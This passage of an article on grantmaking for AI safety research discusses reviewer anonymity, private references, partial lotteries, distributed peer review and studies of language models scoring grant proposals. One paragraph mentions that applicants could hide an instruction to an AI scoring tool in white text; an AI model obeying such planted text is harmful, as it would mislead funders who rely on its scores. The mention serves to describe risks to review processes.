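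Without an explanation, applicants can't correct a reviewer's mistake. In one of Zhang's examples, which he altered to protect the people involved, an academic claimed to have a new line of research. Zhang asked a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said it was common. The scientist was probably right, but experts can be wrong about novelty, as one reviewer of MIRI's delay paper apparently was. An applicant who knew about the objection could have tried to show what was new.

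In another case, Zhang had minor concerns about an applicant's history, but a different funder paid for the project before he could investigate. He later found that none of the problems he had feared had arisen. If LTFF had been the only possible funder, the applicant might have lost the grant over those concerns without ever learning what they were. Zhang also acknowledged that applicants have little reason to complain in public when they have only a few funders to apply to next time.

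### Private references and old grudges

People often say things in a private reference that they wouldn't write in a review. When Zhang asked another grantmaker why they had rejected an applicant, he learned of serious doubts about the project leader's professional competence, in a sensitive field where mistakes could do harm. In other cases, rumours led him to investigate and find credible evidence of misconduct, such as plagiarism or faked data. A funder that relied only on signed reviews might have missed these problems.

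Scott Alexander asked why funders didn't have a private channel for asking each other about applicants. Zhang replied that they were working on one. Caleb Parikh added that LTFF and one Open Philanthropy team had exchanged information fairly regularly for about a year, though data protection rules made this difficult for most applications.

A commenter called Yellow objected that LTFF's reasons for not publishing its criticisms applied equally to sharing them with other funders. If a criticism was too subjective to publish, spreading it privately could do more damage, because the applicant would never have a chance to answer it. Yellow thought funders should make most serious accusations public and drop most of the others.

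Zhang Linch would share only some kinds of information with other funders. He wouldn't tell them that a proposal had narrowly missed LTFF's standard, that he disliked work they could read for themselves, or that someone had missed a deadline because of a family tragedy. He would pass on concerns about character, opinions of work that only LTFF had seen, and an outside expert's view of whether research was really new. Passing on an expert's view is risky in a small field, since several funders could end up repeating one scientist's opinion.

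An anonymous reviewer can also act on an old grudge, hold back a rival or steal an unpublished idea. In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 applicants have a serious problem, and every applicant has one referee who would know about it.

| | Referee's name stays private | Applicant learns the name |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems reported | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Sound applicants wrongly accused | 45 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
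| Share of accusations that are true | 64% | 77% |

Private references catch 50 more real problems but lead to 36 more false accusations. If the funder believed every accusation, they would be better if missing a real problem was at least 72% as bad as rejecting a sound applicant. That is plausible for potentially dangerous research, but less so for a small computing grant. The funder can improve on both columns by asking the referee for a date, a document or a second witness before it acts.

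### Names that only the funder knows

Most funders that keep reviewers anonymous to others still know who they are. They can check reviewers for conflicts of interest, notice if one is always harsh about the same rival, and stop asking that person. Applicants have to trust the funder to do this, and so do outsiders, as when an unnamed expert praised MIRI's work in 2017. But a busy funder with two available experts may be reluctant to drop one.

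A funder can also send applicants the full reviews without the names, as the NSF does. In a small field, staff could rewrite the reviews to hide each reviewer's style, but distinctive opinions would still reveal who wrote them, and the rewriting would take time, which funders are short of.

Reviewers could also split their reviews into technical criticisms for the applicant and a confidential note about the team for the funder. The psychiatry journal asked its reviewers not to write confidential notes, so that everything they had to say would be in the report. But grant reviewers have to judge people as well as methods, and a confidential note may be the only way to get an honest answer about whether the applicant can manage a team. A grudge is also easiest to hide in such a note, so the funder should check anything in it that could decide the outcome.

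One forum commenter suggested that funders share information in a channel where only grantmakers could post but anyone could read. The commenter would have been happy to share almost all of their own thoughts there. Grantmakers would still need somewhere private for accusations they hadn't yet checked.

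## What has been tried to get better reviews from few experts?

The platform grantmaking.ai, which opened its first funding round in 2026, lets anyone post, whereas the forum commenter wanted a channel only for grantmakers. It is one of several attempts to find more reviewers or make better use of those a funder already has. Nearly all trials of such methods were outside AI safety, at science agencies, observatories and conferences. They usually measured speed or agreement, which are much easier to measure than whether a funder chose better research.

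### Public reviews, training and new recruits

On grantmaking.ai, people who want money for work on catastrophic risks from AI publish most of their application, and other users can endorse or criticise it. The first round offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Three named reviewers aimed to make the decisions by late July: Ryan Kidd of MATS, Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research firm Arb, and Marcus Abramovitch, who had questioned whether the field needs more grantmakers. The organisers also set aside $100,000 for the people who wrote the best comments to give away. They hope people who have never worked for a funder will use the site to show they can judge proposals.

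This would help funders, who have to assess most candidates without seeing any of their reviews. But readers can tell within minutes whether a review is clear, possibly years before they learn whether it was right. Someone who writes well in favour of popular projects could therefore earn a budget long before anyone knows whether the projects worked. Critics also have to post in public, which may deter them, so a project with ten endorsements and no criticism may still have serious faults.

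The reviewers could see one another's scores, though the organisers had considered hiding them. One reader suggested collecting each reviewer's opinion privately before the discussion and comparing it with their opinion afterwards. This would take almost no extra effort and would give the platform independent scores, which AI safety funders rarely have.

Fellowships, such as the one at Coefficient Giving, let people learn on the job. This matters more for grantmaking than for policy research, where a beginner can read years of published reports, because most of the reasoning behind AI safety grants is in private documents that only a funder's staff can open. But fellows take time from experienced grantmakers, who are already scarce. A mentor who spends five hours a week on a fellow for twelve weeks gives up 60 hours, enough to assess about 17 applications at LTFF's 2023 pace. That time is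 well spent if the fellow stays for a few years, but not if they go back to research. No funder seems to have published a comparison of its fellows' decisions with those of experienced colleagues, though a funder could make one by giving both groups the same past proposals.

A funder can also hire grantmakers from other fields. Few people at the main AI safety funders seem to have worked for a traditional foundation, where staff often publish a scoring rubric and explain their decisions to applicants. Someone with that background could take over checking budgets and references and judging whether a team can deliver. For a proposal on deception probes, for example, the funder would still need a specialist to look at the training data, but perhaps only for an hour.

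Paying outside specialists for their time is cheap. At $200 an hour, eight hours of expert reading costs $1,600, or 2% of an $80,000 grant, the same share that Lightcone Commons normally charges donors. It's less clear that offering money would get funders much more of that time. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports, citing a personal communication, that academics turn down nine out of ten review requests from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public research funder. Many of those academics presumably knew enough to help but were busy, and a fee might persuade some of them. But in agent foundations, a funder may run out of people to ask.

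### Reading less for each decision

FAR.AI, which has $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give to academics and independent researchers, considers only researchers whom experts with a strong track record have nominated. In *Grantmaking*, it attributes this restriction to "limited evaluation capacity" and says it plans to open public calls later. Nomination saves a great deal of reading, but it excludes researchers whom no established expert knows.

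Machine learning conferences have also started to limit who can submit. For 2027, ICLR restricts submissions from authors who have never published at a major venue. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) simulated this rule with a model fitted to the two-committee experiments at NeurIPS. The rule blocked 3.6% of papers and saved about 4% of reviewing hours. Newcomers to the field led 76% of the blocked papers, although the model gave them the same range of ability as everyone else. Past acceptance was a poor sign of ability because it depended on the same unreliable reviews. A nomination from someone who knows the researcher's work is probably more informative, but it puts newcomers at a similar disadvantage.

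Arbuzov and colleagues prefer to let everyone submit and to read most papers less closely. An AI check first screens out the least ready fifth of submissions. One author of each submission also serves as a reader. Readers sort short summaries of the remaining papers, ten at a time, and 20 people see each summary. Only the top 300 of every 1,000 papers get three full reviews. In the simulation, this took 3.4 expert hours per submission instead of six. The design accepted 95.5% of the papers whose true rank was between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under the present system.

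The result depends heavily on the untested assumption that a reader who spends six minutes on a summary judges it as accurately as a reviewer who spends two hours on the paper. Arbuzov and colleagues report that their design still comes out ahead even if this assumption is quite wrong. But "quality" in their model means whatever readers agree on, and all of them can miss a flaw that isn't visible in the summary. Twenty people spending six minutes each on the deception probe EOI would take the same total time as one two-hour review, and would probably give the funder a better idea of whether experts consider the project important. But they wouldn't learn how the researcher planned to produce her examples of lying unless she had mentioned it in the EOI.

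Stafford (2026) describes an experiment by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders work, to test whether agency staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed. It is a shadow experiment, so the predictions don't affect anyone's application. UKRI is leading the participation, and the funding schemes involved should finish by the end of 2026. The result will matter to AI safety funders because their first readers reject so many applications.

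Funders can also save time when reviewing organisations they already know. For a renewal, the reviewer can look at results instead of a plan. If the first grant paid for probes that detect deception, for example, the reviewer can check whether they detected it in data that the researcher hadn't used for training. Quick renewals favour people who already have grants, so a funder might want a full review every few years.

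Sharing files would save time when several funders assess the same applicant. If five funders each spend ten hours on one organisation, much of that time goes on finding out the same things about its budget, staff and other income. On grantmaking.ai, applicants keep one profile for all donors and can copy in an application they wrote for SFF. Sharing facts this way does little harm, but funders who see each other's verdicts before forming their own may all end up repeating the same opinion.

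### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers pick the best and worst proposals, and the funder draws lots among those in between. The Volkswagen Foundation, Germany's largest private research funder, began awarding some grants by lot in 2017, in a programme for "exceptionally daring new ideas". It kept peer review alongside the draw. According to Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* (2020), an interim assessment found that the lottery supported risky research and gave niche subjects a better chance. Much of the evidence was the opinions of grant winners, who had good reason to like the method, and it was too early to tell whether the research would be any better.

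The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that runs experiments on research funding, has since simulated and tried partial lotteries. Its report *A year in metascience* (2025) argues that there isn't enough evidence to call them a highly effective tool.

A worked example suggests that partial lotteries do little harm and bring modest savings. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals, two reviewers for each and money for 20. A single reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.3, and quality follows a bell curve. If the funder takes the 20 proposals with the best average scores, their true quality will average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean of all 100. If it takes the top ten and draws another ten by lot from the next 20, this falls to 0.89. A lottery among all 100 would reduce it to zero. The partial lottery loses so little because two reviewers can't rank the middle proposals well.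 But the funder still needs all 200 reviews, and saves only the time its staff would have spent arguing about close cases.

A lottery among the middle proposals is easier to justify if the value of proposals follows a bell curve. If one of them could be worth a hundred of the others, and a reviewer can explain why, it makes no sense to give it a 50% chance of funding. A funder that expects such proposals could let reviewers choose a favourite to fund before the draw, as with a golden ticket.

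### Applicants who review one another

In distributed peer review, everyone who applies for money also has to review. The workload therefore grows with the number of applications, and so does the number of reviewers. UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026), the rules for a call for AI research, sets out how this works:

1. Each team nominates up to two members as reviewers.
2. UKRI divides the applications into two pools. Teams in Pool A review only applications from Pool B, and the other way round.
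3. An algorithm gives each team six to ten applications. None comes from the reviewer's own institution, and no two teams review each other.
4. Reviewers have four weeks to score each application from 1 to 6 and explain the score. Applicants get the comments unedited, without the reviewer's name.
5. Moderators look for poor or unfair reviews and can advise UKRI to leave them out. A team that misses the deadline without a good excuse loses its own application, and a team that gives low scores without justifying them may lose it too.

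The pools are the main protection against reviewers marking down their rivals. In a single ranking, a reviewer who gives a strong competitor a 1 might move up a place. If Pool A and Pool B are ranked separately and reviewers in Pool A score only proposals in Pool B, they can't affect their own ranking. The drawback is that one pool may happen to be stronger, and if the funder takes the same number of winners from each, some good proposals will lose to weaker ones.

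The NSF has tried rewarding reviewers whose rankings match the overall result. This discourages careless and spiteful scores, but it also penalises the only reviewer to notice a real flaw.

The largest comparison comes from ALMA, a group of radio telescopes in Chile. By 2019 it needed 158 panel members, and a typical member read about 100 proposals. It moved to distributed review in 2021, and now about 1,000 people a year each rank sets of ten proposals. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compares the two systems across more than 20,000 proposals. Both tended to favour the same kinds of applicant and project, and individual reviewers disagreed widely in both. In the latest round, reviewers rated 10% of the written comments as low quality, and junior people's comments were no worse than senior people's. ALMA started hiding applicants' names when it changed systems,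 so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The similar overall patterns also don't mean that the same proposals would have won under both systems.

The Volkswagen Foundation put the same 140 proposals through both distributed review and a conventional panel. In the distributed review, 323 applicants read four or five proposals each. For the panel, staff drew up a shortlist that eight panelists then considered. According to *Applicants as reviewers*, an evaluation of the trial, the applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven. Only three were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. When the evaluators repeatedly resampled the applicants' reviews, an average of 5.5 of the ten winners were chosen again. Differences between proposals explained only about 9% of the variation in scores, so it would take roughly ten reviewers per proposal to reach a reliability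 of 0.5.

The Volkswagen Foundation reports that the time each person spent on reviews fell by around 60%, but far more people were reviewing. If the foundation was comparing the applicants with its eight panellists, the total time spent on reviews rose about sixteenfold.

UKRI's own trial was more encouraging. The UK Metascience Unit reports that the trial cut about three months from the process, making it 53–65% faster than a typical UKRI call. Agreement rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, about what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. In a survey, 84% of applicants agreed that reviewing had expanded their knowledge of the field. UKRI plans to use the method more widely, according to RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*.

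An AI safety funder with a large open call could get many more opinions by having applicants review each other's proposals. If each of AISI's 800 applicant teams had spent half an hour on each of eight expressions of interest, the reviews would have taken 3,200 hours in total but only four hours per team. If a single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.2, the average of eight scores would have a reliability of 0.67.

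The safeguards are a bigger drawback in a small specialty. Suppose five teams propose deception probes, and three end up in one pool and two in the other. There are six pairs of teams in opposite pools, and each pair can produce only one review because two teams can't review each other. The five proposals would therefore get at most six reviews in total from probe specialists, when 20 would be possible without the safeguards. If each proposal gets eight reviews, people from other areas would write at least 34 of the 40.

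Applicants who review proposals from a different pool can't improve their own rank by giving a rival a low score, but they may weaken a competitor for the next grant. They may also sincerely believe that the rival's method won't work, and a moderator who isn't a specialist would struggle to tell a sincere low score from a strategic one. RoRI (2025) lists "theft of ideas" among the concerns about distributed review, and in a field this small, a reviewer who stole an idea would already have the skills to use it. Some proposals also describe ways to make a model dangerous, and a funder shouldn't send those to eight people it doesn't know.

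The method therefore seems best suited to the first stage of a broad call, with specialists reading the proposals that pass. It would be a poor fit for a fund that takes applications all year, because such a fund has no fixed group of applicants to review one another.

### Language models as reviewers

UKRI has a strong reason to want help from AI. It now awards half as many grants as seven years ago, while applications have risen by more than 80%, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. UKRI gave Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) access to 2,267 applications in the social sciences, engineering and physical sciences, including rejected ones, for *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*.

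The applications were confidential, so the researchers had to work in a secure offline environment and use models small enough to run there. They asked six models to score each application against UKRI's criteria several times, with slightly different wording, and averaged the results. Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model from Google, performed best. The table compares its agreement with individual experts to the experts' agreement with one another.

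| | Correlation with a reviewer | Correlation with a panellist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Another human in the same role | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Gemma was only slightly worse than a human reviewer. Its choice of the better of two applications would have agreed with the reviewers' average score 57–61% of the time. It did much worse compared with panellists, but they had read the reviewers' comments before scoring, which would bring the panellists' scores closer together. The model saw only the vision and approach sections, while the human reviewers could also judge the team and the budget.

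These correlations are low partly because the reviewers disagree with each other. When two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, a perfect measure of their shared judgement would correlate with either reviewer's scores at only about 0.49. After correcting for this disagreement, the correlation with the reviewers' shared judgement was about 0.4 for Gemma's scores and about 0.5 for a single human's.

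An earlier test gives reason to doubt what the models' scores measure. Sandström and Thelwall used 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Gemma's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.33 when it saw only the title and summary, and at 0.24 when it saw the full text. The sample is small, but a model that was checking the method should have done better with the full text. It may have learned which subjects and styles experts tend to like. If so, it would rate a fashionable, well-written probe proposal highly and overlook the problem with the probe's training data.

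Neither study tested the most capable models available, so the results don't establish a limit on what AI can do. Those models have improved a great deal since Gemma 3 came out. But a stronger model won't necessarily agree much more with reviewers, because their own scores are so inconsistent. If it found a flaw that they all missed, its correlation with their scores would go down. A better test would be to insert known mistakes into sound proposals and count how many the model finds, and reviewers could take the same test.

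La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, uses language models to help reject proposals. Sandström and Thelwall explain that the proposals with the lowest AI scores go to two experts for a quick look. If both experts also consider a proposal weak, the foundation rejects it without the usual three detailed reviews. So far this has reduced the number of reviews only slightly, but it limits the damage from a bad AI score because either expert can send the proposal on to full review.

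Models can also help with parts of reviewing while people make the decisions. Since 2023, ALMA has used machine learning to infer reviewers' expertise from their earlier proposals and match them with new ones. ICLR offered reviewers AI suggestions on their finished reviews, and 27% of those who accepted the suggestions changed their reviews. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a project of about £200,000 that tests models as a third reviewer, as a summariser of other reviews, and as a set of specialists that each score one criterion.

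Among AI safety funders, Manifund has been the most open about using such a tool. It built its tool, Manival, in a couple of weeks as an experiment. For each criterion a donor cares about, such as the team's expertise, one model searches the web and gives a score with reasons. Another model, Claude Opus, combines these into an overall rating from 0 to 10. Donors can write their own criteria, and Manival can imitate how a particular grantmaker might think. Its developers expected it to be most useful for pointing out promising projects, and didn't want people to defer to it.

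One user tried Manival on an applicant he knew and was surprised by the low score. Manival had taken off points because it found no information about the team's background, although plenty was available. A donor who didn't know the applicant would probably have believed the score. This was an early version, and later models may search better, but anyone using such a tool should ask it for the evidence behind each claim. If a model lists nine earlier papers that have already tried a method, a grantmaker can look them up, which is much easier than checking a score of 4 out of 10 with no explanation.

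Applicants can use AI as well. They can keep revising a draft with a model until its score goes up, without changing the research. Short expressions of interest may be especially easy to polish this way. Applicants could also hide an instruction to the model in the document, for example in white text. The Robertson Trust's *Relaunching our Large Grants* reports that the trust, a charitable funder, had more AI-generated applications, lower quality and a falling success rate before it paused its large grants for most new applicants in May 2026.

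Confidentiality is a further obstacle. UKRI lets reviewers use generative AI to improve the wording of a review, but they may not enter any part of an application or ask the tool to assess it. A funder can keep applications confidential by running a model on its own computers, as UKRI did for the trial, but this limits it to models it can download. AI safety funders also have to consider who made the model, because a proposal to expose weaknesses in one company's systems shouldn't depend on a score from that company's product.

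### Checking the judgements later

A funder can try most of these methods without affecting anyone's grant. For one round, it could have a language model score every application, hide those scores from the reviewers, and then ask an expert to look at the applications where the model and the reviewers differed most. RoRI's experiment with staff predictions works similarly. The Volkswagen Foundation went further by paying for two complete reviews of the same call, and found that the choice of system changed most of the winners.

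Forecasts would be more useful if reviewers made them before the decision, including for proposals they wanted to reject. Open Philanthropy's staff made theirs for grants they were recommending. A reviewer who dislikes the deception probe proposal could give a 20% chance that the probes will beat a transcript-reading baseline on a model they weren't trained on. If the funder rejects the proposal, it can still check a different forecast, such as whether anyone else will publish that result within two years. Someone other than the reviewer should decide whether each forecast came true.

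A partial lottery would also let a funder measure what its money achieves. Among proposals that went into the draw, only chance separates the winners from the losers, so the funder could follow both groups for several years and compare them. It could also check whether winners with higher review scores did better than other winners. But if half of the winners succeeded and only a quarter of the losers did, the funder would need about 55 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten winners and ten losers in each round, that would take six rounds.

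Outside researchers can do some of this work. The UK Metascience Unit has given five groups of universities access to UKRI's award data. The unit and Open Philanthropy also funded a £5 million call, which paid for 23 projects on how science works. AI safety funders have far fewer grants to study, but they could pool their grant data with the applicants' permission.

The table rates the evidence for each remedy. All of this evidence comes from other fields, except for funders' own accounts and a few small experiments such as Manival.

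| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training fellowships and courses | Too few grantmakers | Weak: funders' own accounts |
| Recruits from other fields; paid specialists | Too few hours from people who know the subject | Weak: no trial in AI safety |
| Public reviews | New reviewers have no record to show | Weak: a first round in 2026 |
| Short summaries, with full reviews for finalists | Time spent on proposals that will fail | Limited: a simulation fitted to conference data |
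| Quick renewals and shared files | Funders repeat the same work | Weak: plausible but not tested |
| Partial lottery | Time spent on near-ties; bias in close decisions | Limited: the UK Metascience Unit found the evidence insufficient |
| Distributed peer review | Too few reviewers; unreliable scores | Good for speed and reliability, none for better research |
| AI scores | Time spent on weak proposals | Moderate for medium-sized models, little for the strongest ones |
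| AI suggestions to reviewers | Careless or unclear reviews | Limited: some reviewers revised their reviews |
| Double scoring | Nobody knows how often reviewers disagree | Good: several funders and conferences have measured it |
| Forecasts and later checks | Nobody knows whose judgement is good | Limited: possible to do, but no proof that it improves decisions |
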